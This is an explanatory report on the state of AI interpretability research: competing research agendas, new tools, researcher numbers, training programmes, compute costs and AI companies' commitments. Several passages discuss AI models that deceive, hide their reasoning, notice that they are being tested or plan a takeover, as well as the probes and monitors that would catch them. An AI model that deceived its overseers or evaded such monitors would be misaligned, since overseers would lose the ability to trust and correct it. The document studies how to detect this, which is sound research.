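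Critics fear that this pragmatic approach will leave too little support for the research that leads to breakthroughs. One commenter on the post remarked that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability takes more resources than studying a model from outside, but pragmatists compare the two on the same tasks, so projects survive if they score well, whether or not they produce understanding. It counts natural language autoencoders among the failures, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation and the tool may report thoughts the model never had. The second concern is fair, but the tool also helped researchers find the training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's unwanted Russian replies,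 so an untraceable explanation can still be useful if somebody checks it.

Nanda and colleagues agree with their critics that part of the field should do undirected basic science, though they disagree among themselves about how large a part. They argue that basic science attracts researchers anyway, so one additional researcher will probably achieve more by working on a safety problem with a measurable result. This depends on how many people already do each kind of work, and they admit that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Their advice is also less secure now, because Anthropic's team has since moved in the direction they recommend.

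### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey's announcement came on 3 December 2026, about a year after DeepMind's. His reasons concern the demand for interpretability more than the failure of the old programme. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing, and more incidents need investigation. The company also has to explain their causes to the public in terms people can follow. And it wants to predict how a training method will affect a model's alignment, so that it can prevent some problems.

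The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down and on tracing bad behaviour to its causes. It still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. It has also tended to work more freely than DeepMind recommends. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's group, which had five members in 2025, would pick a strange behaviour, follow its curiosity until it understood the behaviour, and use an objective task mainly as a final check. They considered the group unusually successful, which suggests that skilled researchers can do without some of DeepMind's rules.

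Both teams belong to companies that sell AI models and need answers about them quickly. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed direction to prove their worth to Google, and point out that several researchers outside the AI companies had argued for much the same approach. But a priority that suits a company about to release a model may not suit a university, and the two teams' agreement would be stronger evidence if their circumstances differed more.

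### Reading concepts without listing every part

Some of Anthropic's newer research studies models at a higher level of abstraction than individual features and circuits. For example, the *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, lists words for the concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer. In the Dallas example, a good list would include "Texas", although the model never writes the word.

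A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. It records how much each output of a calculation changes when somebody nudges each input slightly. If a nudge in a certain direction at a middle layer makes the model more inclined to produce "Texas", then that direction probably has something to do with Texas. The sensitivities vary with the text, so the researchers average the tables from a large number of positions:

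J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) ÷ n

Multiplying a layer's activations by J gives the readout.

Noise can spoil such an average. Suppose, with invented values, that the sensitivity for "Texas" is 2 at three positions and −6 at a fourth, where the calculation went wrong. The average is 0, so "Texas" drops out of the readout. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts the activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each table. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that produce poor readouts. Without the fourth position, the average in the example is 2.

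In the researchers' tests, the new lens brought out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one. They ask readers to treat this result like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so it needs confirmation. Either lens, once computed, needs only one multiplication per layer, whereas a natural language autoencoder must write an explanation for each activation, so a lens is a more plausible tool for monitoring at scale. But a lens does not explain how the model arrived at Texas, and because its readout consists of single tokens, it may not capture concepts well if they take a sentence to express.

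### Were the neurons readable all along?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on complete understanding too early. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, disputes the assumption that led to sparse autoencoders, which is that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata had helped establish that assumption in 2020, when he and Olah helped write a paper about the image model InceptionV1. One neuron in the model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and it became a standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings.

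When Cammarata returned to the images years later, he asked what they might all have in common and almost immediately saw a V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

He believes that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have a similar explanation, which he calls *recursive generalisation*. A neuron learns one pattern and then extends it to related ones. Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay, describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

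Cammarata collects the inputs that activate a neuron, partly with modern AI tools, and looks for a description that isn't just a list of nouns. Obscure inputs may need decoding first. One neuron in a frontier model responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. Dean Ball of OpenAI gives an invented example in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, where a neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, insulin and other things that are connected because Italy produces them all.

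A neuron can respond in two directions, positive and negative, called poles. Round shapes, for instance, push the V-shape neuron in the opposite direction from V shapes. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

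If this is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first building a second network to untangle them. Cammarata adds that the work should get easier over time, because each neuron that researchers explain narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than extracting one important concept from it. He thinks "deception", for example, is probably a rough label for many smaller mechanisms that nobody will identify without looking inside the network. The pragmatists advise almost the reverse. They would choose the problem first and understand only as much of the network as it requires. The idea that reading neurons could be most of what interpretability needs is, by Cammarata's own account, highly speculative.

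### What the new figures do and do not measure

The most striking comparison concerns GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of them, or about 5,200. He now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. The size of the sample is not the problem. Its margin of error is roughly

2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.04

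or four percentage points either way.

But the two figures measure different things. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether a model could use the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text. A neuron that responded strongly to one thing and weakly to fifty others could fail this test, because the explanation would miss the fifty. The new count includes neurons that have one main meaning, even if they also have offshoots or respond weakly to other things. The same neuron could therefore fail in 2023 and pass in 2026 even if nobody had learned anything new about it. The tools have also improved, and the two percentages don't show how much of the rise is due to better tools and how much to the change in what was measured. Comparing the 1.7% with the 90%, as some enthusiasts did, is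 even worse, because the 90% comes from a different model.

Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the essay's example neurons still seem to him to have more than one meaning, and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the big picture. Ball offered his Italian neuron in support of Cammarata, but it also illustrates this worry, since a clever observer can find a common theme in almost any list. Researchers could address this by writing down each description and testing it on new inputs. They could also run the same audit on a random network, as Heap and colleagues recommend for autoencoders. If people found one main job for most of its neurons too, the 90% figure would mean much less.

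Nanda's objection about completeness would apply even if every description were correct. He doubts that understanding some of what each neuron does can guarantee a full picture of the model. If researchers understand 97% of neuron poles (Cammarata's 90% plus his 7%), and the ones they don't understand are spread at random, the chance that they understand all 50 poles used in a piece of reasoning is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. Cammarata can reply that the neurons they understand would help explain the rest. That reply is weaker against Nanda's example, in which a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Researchers could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan.

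Neurons are also only part of a language model. Cammarata's colleague Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will work for every part. He thinks the layers that contain the neurons are already fairly tractable, but he expects researchers to need other methods for attention, which moves information between words, and for the shared channel that connects the layers.

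Mowshowitz quotes an observer who saw OpenAI staff from outside the field treat the essay as a historic event, while interpretability researchers called it fine. Cammarata describes his claim as a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, benefits from optimism about interpretability. Cammarata may still be right, and his rereading of the cat-and-car neuron is persuasive, but the case that most of a frontier model is readable still rests on a preliminary audit by people who want that to be true.

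### The case for other methods

Some critics doubt that this kind of research can ever provide the assurance Amodei wants. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, saying in an October 2024 talk that, for fundamental reasons, he did not think people would ever interpret what happens inside these networks, though they might find interesting clues. He would rather build AI whose process for reaching an answer can be broken down into interpretable parts. Nanda and colleagues see some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most powerful models.

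Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the bottom-up approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard neural networks as complex systems, whose overall behaviour is hard to deduce from their small parts, so they would start with the large-scale patterns that represent concepts. In what is evidently his comment under DeepMind's post, Hendrycks calls the mechanistic programme's disappointing results entirely foreseeable. His position is closer to the pragmatists' than his tone suggests, because steering a model away from test awareness also starts with a concept and ignores the small parts. His remaining disagreement is mostly with Cammarata, who thinks the answers lie in the small parts.

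Neel Nanda runs an interpretability team, but his interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises his view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic way for researchers to understand enough of a model's messiness to give the robust guarantees that some people want. His 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues that if a method misses part of a model's computation, its failure to find deception doesn't prove that there is none. He doesn't think that studying outputs will be highly reliable either, and he recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

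That recommendation depends on the layers failing in different cases. If a behavioural test and a probe each independently miss 30% of deceptive models, together they miss 9%, but if they miss the same models, they still miss 30%. A probe therefore adds little, however accurate it is, if it detects only what a reader could learn from the chain of thought. A probe that detects reasoning the model never writes down adds much more, and it becomes more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative. The potential to detect this unwritten reasoning is the best argument against moving interpretability funding to behavioural methods.

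### Where the next researcher or dollar should go

On the pragmatic view, additional researchers should work on specific problems in current models and try prompts, probes and steering before inventing new methods. Additional funding should go to whatever that work is short of, such as realistic test cases and shared datasets. Cammarata's view implies the much larger project of mapping a whole network neuron by neuron, which would need a great deal of computing power, as well as people to check the description of each neuron. On Bengio's view, the money should go to new kinds of AI system, and on Hendrycks and Hiscott's view, it should go to research that starts with patterns across the whole network.

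The choice depends heavily on when very powerful AI arrives. Research that takes 6 to 18 months from December 2026 will yield results between June 2027 and June 2028, which may be too late if such AI arrives in 2027. In that case, a complete map of a network has little chance of being finished in time unless Cammarata is right about how quickly the work speeds up. If such AI arrives in 2029 or later, the ambitious programmes have time to recover from a few more setbacks.

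Most additional researchers should therefore probably do pragmatic work, as long as they concentrate on what other methods cannot detect. But somebody should test Cammarata's claim soon. Qwen3-32B is open, so an independent team could take a few hundred of its neurons, test his kind of description on fresh text and repeat the test on a copy with random weights. This would cost very little compared with a complete map. If the descriptions passed these tests and helped auditors find planted flaws, there would be a strong case for moving money back towards understanding whole networks.

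## Would more researchers speed it up?

Amodei's first suggestion is that more people should work on interpretability. The field is small enough that a few hundred recruits would make it noticeably larger, and programmes that train researchers get far more applicants than they can take. But tripling the number of researchers would not necessarily triple the pace of research, and newcomers take time to become useful.

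### How many people work on interpretability?

Nobody keeps a register of interpretability researchers. A tally of organisations that mainly do such work found roughly 120 full-time people in September 2025, including about 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Goodfire. It relies on team pages, publications and some guesswork, and leaves out Google DeepMind's team and most people in universities. The error could be large, since the same data listed 10 safety researchers at a university centre that put its own number at about 18.

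AI companies don't publish a comparable figure for the people who make models more capable, so this comparison has to use counts of papers instead. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted topic labels from the titles and keywords of papers at five leading conferences. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 100 of about 19,800 papers in 2025, or 0.5%, while 3,720 papers had a keyword containing "language model". Many of those 3,720 papers have nothing to do with making models more capable, and the interpretability label misses research on models' internals that goes by another name.

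Other methods give very different totals. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for the term in Scopus, a database of academic publications, found only 23 items from 2024. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), by the workshop's programme chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, reports that the workshop received 801 submissions in 2026. ICML, the large machine-learning conference that hosted the workshop, received 23,918 submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), so the workshop's total was about 3% of the conference's. The 801 include all submissions, regardless of quality.

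In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety research, which here includes interpreting highly capable systems, grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Interpretability is therefore probably between half a per cent and a few per cent of machine-learning research.

### Courses and fellowships

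Many newcomers enter the field through general AI safety research programmes that offer interpretability as one option. MATS, a non-profit that operates mainly in Berkeley and London, pairs fellows with experienced researchers for a project of about 10 to 12 weeks. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, the company's researchers propose projects, and fellows spend four months on the one they choose. ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the engineering skills that such projects require. In its interpretability week, participants learn to use probes and sparse autoencoders, and they reproduce results from well-known papers.

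| Programme | Recent intake | Rough cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | about 120 from 2,200 applicants (summer 2026) | $41,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | over 200 since early 2025 | $127,000 |
| ARENA | 27 from 571 applicants (May 2026) | £10,000 to £15,000 |

These costs are not strictly comparable. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS, puts the cost of each *additional* fellow at $40,800. The Anthropic figure combines a stipend of $3,850 a week with about $15,000 a month for compute, and leaves out offices and mentors' time. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* gives both amounts. The nearest figure for ARENA is a grant of £817,200, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). The table's estimate assumes the grant paid for two or three courses of about 28 people each.

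By the end of 2025, MATS had supported 446 fellows, who had contributed to more than 150 papers. Kidd says 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety and 10% have founded safety organisations or teams. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% of past cohorts joined the company to work on safety. Some of the work is useful to other researchers. Fellows produced an open-source version of circuit tracing, and one of them led the project behind the J++ lens, whose code Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released.

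It is much harder to tell what these people would have done without the programmes. The programmes report the figures themselves, and none compares participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. ARENA, which is unusually open about this, reports that six of the 26 people who finished its latest course had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Participants' average rating of their own skill in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10. They estimated that learning the whole syllabus alone would have taken nearly ten weeks, which implies that the course saved them about a month.

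Some of the benefit may also come from helping employers choose among candidates. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 30 said it had strengthened their CVs. Those who answered were probably among the more successful and engaged alumni.

Adding up the programmes' intakes would overstate the number of new researchers, because one person can attend several. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants came from safety jobs or other fellowships. Not all participants choose interpretability, either. It featured in 52% of the presentations in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, but the programme has since added tracks in other subjects, including biosecurity.

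Doctoral study is slower, usually taking four years or more, although students can publish useful research long before they finish. People who already have research training in another science could move into the field faster. Amodei particularly encourages neuroscientists, because data is much easier to collect from an artificial network than from a brain, and some of the findings may help them understand brains too. A researcher can record every activation in an open model, disable one neuron and run the same input again. Twelve of the participants in the latest ARENA course already held or were pursuing doctorates, and the group's fields included neuroscience, particle physics and epidemiology.

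### What universities can contribute

Amodei thinks interpretability suits academics because it resembles basic science and much of it needs little computing power. The research described so far supports him. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks, and Heap and colleagues found the flaw in autoencoder scores using open models with at most 7 billion parameters. Even training the natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took only 576 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,700 if each chip rented for $3 an hour.

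University groups can also get recognition for this work. Heidelberg University reports that ICML ranked a paper by two of the university's researchers among the top 2.2% of submissions. The paper describes a fast interpretability method for transformers, the standard design for language models. Academics are at a greater disadvantage when studying the newest commercial models, because the owners rarely share the models' weights and activations.

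They may also have faced prejudice. In 2025 Amodei wrote that mechanistic interpretability sometimes seemed to meet "substantial cultural resistance in academia". He cited reports that ICML had rejected a very popular workshop for reasons that seemed like pretexts, though he did not claim to know that the reports were true. The workshop had first run at ICML the year before, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* had called that a welcome, if late, sign that the field was gaining legitimacy.

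The resistance has probably eased since then, at least among conference organisers. NeurIPS, another leading conference, hosted the workshop at the end of 2025, and more than 600 people attended (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*). ICML (2026) then accepted it again. A single rejection was not strong evidence of hostility anyway, because many good workshops fail to get a place. ICML received about 150 proposals in 2025, and 247 in 2026 for 44 places.

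The number of papers is a newer problem for academics. Submissions to the workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Arditi and colleagues attribute much of this to the natural growth of the research community, but think that AI tools, which make papers easier to produce, have probably played a significant part too. They do not try to separate the two causes. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions to 24%. The chairs, who are specialists, often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims.

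They ran every paper through a program that detects AI-written text. Over 90% of the papers they selected as spotlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while the rejected papers were the most heavily AI-written. The program detects writing style, so it cannot measure whether the research was sound, and some authors use AI only to improve their English. Reviews are changing too, and in 2026 the program flagged the entire text of 17% of them. Among 24 heavily AI-written papers that received both AI-written and human-written reviews, the scores in the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average. A field can therefore receive far more papers without learning much more, especially if its experts spend their time sorting them.

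### How much would each extra researcher add?

A simple model relates the number of researchers, *N*, to the progress they make each year:

progress = constant × *N*^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) captures how well extra people can add to one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises progress by only about 41%, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. To go *S* times faster, a field needs *S*^(1/λ) times as many people:

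| Pace wanted | People needed if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.75 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2.25 times |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 3.4 times | 6.25 times |
| 5 times | 5 times | 8.5 times | 25 times |

These values of λ are illustrative, since nobody has measured λ for interpretability. Economists use the same exponent in models of growth and often assume it is below 1, because people working at the same time may duplicate each other's discoveries. They call this the "stepping on toes" effect. This has happened in interpretability. Amodei recalls that Anthropic and other researchers discovered the usefulness of sparse autoencoders in parallel.

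*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the growth in computer science papers between 2010 and 2025 to growth in the number of authors. The average number of papers per author stayed about the same. If papers measured progress, this would suggest a higher λ, close to 1. But ten teams that make the same discovery can publish ten papers, so paper counts don't show how much work was duplicated.

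Duplicated work may waste less effort in interpretability than in a mature field. Amodei argues that the results on circuits opened many directions that people can pursue in parallel. Some repetition, such as an independent audit of Cammarata's neurons, is also valuable because the field has often trusted results that later proved fragile.

Applied to the tally of 120 people, the model implies that going 2.5 times faster would take about 290 more researchers if λ is 0.75, and 630 more if it is 0.5. Training them at MATS's price would cost only $12 million or $26 million, but their salaries would cost far more. If MATS filled three cohorts of 120 every year, half of the fellows chose interpretability, and 80% of those stayed in it, the field would gain 144 researchers a year. At that rate, adding 290 would take about two years and adding 630 would take more than four. This is optimistic, because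 it assumes that none of them would have joined the field anyway and that nobody leaves it.

Some steps also have to happen in order, so researchers can't divide up all the work as the model assumes. They could not look for circuits made of autoencoder features until those features had been extracted, and they cannot test a monitoring method on a new AI model until it exists. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in order, at a speed that extra people cannot change, the overall speed-up stays below 1 ÷ *s* however many researchers join. That limit is 5 times if *s* is 20% and 2.5 times if it is 40%.

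### Mentors, jobs and training time

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so organisations prefer to hire people who need little supervision. As a result, many promising candidates never get the experience that would make them senior.

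Programmes have nevertheless found many more mentors. MATS had 20 for 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 57 mentors, chosen from 115 applicants, for 98 fellows, and MATS now has about 100 for each cohort of 120. These mentors cover all of AI safety, and ten weeks of part-time advice is a smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. Permanent jobs with good supervision may therefore be a tighter limit than mentors. Of the scholars who stayed on at MATS for its extension phase in spring 2024, 17% had not found employment by that December, a third were doing independent research, and only 6% were working at technical safety organisations.

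Recruiting more beginners would do little about that. MATS received 2,200 applications for 120 places, which suggests that the field doesn't lack enthusiasm. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) starts from the view that technical talent is the bottleneck and examines whether IT consultancies could supply engineers and researchers for safety work. If the people MATS interviewed are right, the most helpful consultants would be those who could work independently or manage others.

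Some people who train in interpretability will end up working on something else. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) said they were working on AI capabilities. But fewer than half of the alumni answered, and those working on capabilities may have been less willing to reply. Moves into other kinds of safety research are probably more common, and these still help safety but don't speed up interpretability. The Anthropic programme also trains people for other work. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems.

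Time may be the hardest constraint. Applications for MATS's autumn 2026 programme closed on 7 June, and the programme ended on 4 December. About 75% of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, according to MATS (2025). On that schedule, someone who applies in December 2026 would finish training between December 2027 and mid-2028, although fellows produce research during it.

Suppose very powerful AI arrives in December 2029 and the field's goal is to average 2.5 times its expected pace over the three years until then. If the recruits contribute nothing in the first year, the field has to move at (3 × 2.5 − 1) ÷ 2 = 3.25 times the expected pace in the other two. It would then need 4.8 times as many people instead of 3.4 if λ is 0.75, and 10.6 times as many instead of 6.25 if λ is 0.5. If such AI arrives in December 2027, most of the recruits will still be in training.

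Short timelines therefore favour people who can already run a research project, such as physicists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers from other specialities. They still have to convince an employer, and the people MATS interviewed said that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently. The interviewees also expect their organisations to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it. They expect to want more judgement about which questions to pursue, which they find the hardest skill to teach.

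## What if AI companies moved compute and staff to it?

An AI company can avoid some of these delays by moving current employees to interpretability, since they know its systems and have permission to use them. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move didn't directly help interpretability, but it involved nearly four times as many people as the roughly 40 who worked on interpretability at the company in September 2025. Not every product engineer would make a good interpretability researcher, but the research also needs people who can build software and run large experiments.

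### What only the developers have

Developers have the weights of their newest models, the training data, and the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Anthropic's researchers used an early version of the model and its training data to explain why Claude gave unwanted replies in Russian. An outsider with only the finished chatbot could not have done this.

Researchers can also use checkpoints to find out when a model acquired a trait. Suppose a company has saved 1,000 checkpoints and the trait, once learned, does not disappear. Testing the middle checkpoint shows which half of training the trait arose in, and each further test halves the remaining period. Ten tests are enough to narrow it to the gap between two neighbouring checkpoints, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The researchers then need to search only about a thousandth of the training data.

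AI companies have less exclusive control over large clusters of chips than over the weights of their unreleased models, which nobody rents out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used under half. Other people can therefore rent chips, at least until the leading companies take a larger share.

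### What the compute pays for

The clearest public example of the computing resources this research can require comes from Google DeepMind. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the company's open Gemma 2 models. They ran the models on a large body of text and saved the activations to disk so that many autoencoders could learn from the same data. If a layer produces 4,000 activations per token and each takes two bytes, the activations for a billion tokens fill 8 terabytes for one layer, or 320 terabytes for 40 layers. The team saved about 20 pebibytes, or 22,500 terabytes.

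The project used over 20% of the compute that OpenAI had needed to train GPT-3, which comes to about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the cost of training a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters, on 8 trillion tokens took about 4.3 × 10²³ operations by this estimate. Training the autoencoders therefore took roughly 15% as much compute. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, that compute would cost about $125,000. Storing the activations at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $450,000 a month, so storage could easily cost more than compute.

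In December 2025 the company released *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. This required storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as before, and training autoencoders and related tools with over a trillion parameters in total. A large company can easily afford this, but the Gemma models are small. If similar tools for a frontier model also took 15% of the model's training compute, and the model had cost $1 billion to train, the tools would cost $150 million, and the developer would need a new set for its next model. Nobody knows whether the share would stay at 15% for a model that large.

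In each causal test, researchers change part of a model's computation and run the model again to see what happens to the answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 50-token prompt in a model with 100 billion parameters takes 10¹³ operations. Testing each of 30 million features on 1,000 such prompts would take 3 × 10²³ operations and cost about $625,000 on the same assumptions. But many mechanisms depend on features acting together, and there are about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs of features. Testing every pair on a single prompt would cost over $9 billion, so researchers need a way to choose which pairs to test.

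The compute a company needs to monitor its models while customers use them depends mostly on the tool. The following table assumes that each tool reads one layer of the same model, which has 10,000 activations per layer and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Tool applied to every token | Operations per token | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 2 × 10⁴ | one ten-millionth |
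| Jacobian lens | 2 × 10⁹ | about 1% |
| Sparse autoencoder with 16 million features | 3 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 times |
| Natural language autoencoder writing 500 tokens | 10¹⁴ | 500 times |

A company could run thousands of probes on every conversation for almost nothing, but explaining every token in words would be far too expensive. It could instead use probes to select which tokens to explain. If they selected one token in 10,000, the explanations would add only about 5% to the cost of running the model. This would work only if the probes picked the right tokens, which someone would have to test on models with known faults.

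### How much do the companies spend?

AI companies say little about their interpretability budgets. The most useful figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), the first public account of how the company divides its compute. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week, and 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI.

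Press accounts of these figures do not report interpretability separately. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that the 6% covers alignment, interpretability and evaluations, and that the sample ran from 13 to 20 July. Interpretability's share of the research compute could be 3%, or a small fraction of 1%. A single week may also be unusual, since one large training run would reduce the safety percentage even if the safety teams used as many chips as usual.

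Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capabilities equally. It may have counted some interpretability research this way. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, so a low percentage doesn't necessarily mean a company neglects it.

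Even a small percentage of an AI company's compute spending can be a lot of money. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of the $10 billion went to AI research, 6% of that half would be $300 million a quarter for safety. A tenth of the safety compute would give interpretability $30 million, while half would give it $150 million, enough for a very different research programme. Neither the share of spending that goes to AI research nor interpretability's share of safety compute has been published.

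Less is known about the other companies. In 2025 Amodei credited Google DeepMind and OpenAI with "some interpretability efforts" and urged them to allocate more resources. Neither appears to publish the size of its interpretability team or the team's share of compute. Counts of published work are a poor substitute, because a post can represent anywhere from a week's work to a year's. For example, Anthropic's website listed 35 posts from its interpretability team and 51 from its alignment team in May 2026, but these counts don't show how much work each team did.

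### What Anthropic promised, and what it dropped

Anthropic has made public commitments about how it will use interpretability, but not about how much it will spend on it. The commitments are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals introduced with the third version of its policy for managing the risks of its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic says falling short of the goals would "reflect poorly" on it, so the main penalty is damage to its reputation.

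On 19 October, Anthropic retired the roadmap goal that covered interpretability. Anthropic says it largely met that goal, which it has not yet replaced. The roadmap, updated the same day, has five current goals, none of which mentions interpretability (Anthropic, 2026). Two are policy proposals, and the others concern security, investigating misuse and monitoring AI development inside the company.

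Anthropic thinks it's plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. It expects to be doing systematic alignment audits consistently by then, and interpretability will probably be part of them. But it has no dated public goal for how good the interpretability should be. It might have a private one, since it removes sensitive material from its public roadmap.

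A more useful promise could state in advance what would count as success, as Anthropic did for a goal on another subject. It promised to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people to report weaknesses. Anthropic reports that its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself.

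The interpretability goal had no such standard. A stricter version could require auditors to find, say, 30 percentage points more of the flaws planted in a set of models with internal tools than without them. Whatever number Anthropic chose, outsiders could then tell whether the company had reached it.

The roadmap also records that in May 2026 Anthropic postponed the deadline for one security project by four and a half months to speed up a broader security effort. The company can evidently move resources between safety projects quickly when it wants to, but interpretability has to compete with those projects as well as with new products.

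### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI made the sort of promise that people now want from other companies. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to this problem over four years. The plan included using automated interpretability to search a model's internals for problems.

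The promise was smaller than it sounded. It referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it would acquire later. Suppose that this was 100 units, that the company used all of it in the first year, and that its compute then tripled annually, in line with the growth Josh You gives for OpenAI's compute spending. If the team received its 20 units in equal parts, its share would have been:

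| Year after the promise | Compute used by the company | Compute for the team | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 5 | 0.2% |

So OpenAI could have kept its promise while spending a tiny part of its compute on the problem by the end. It could also have waited until the fourth year to deliver most of the promised compute, and nobody could have shown before then that OpenAI had broken the promise.

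Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving the promised 20% of compute and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. These sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but their account fits Leike's.

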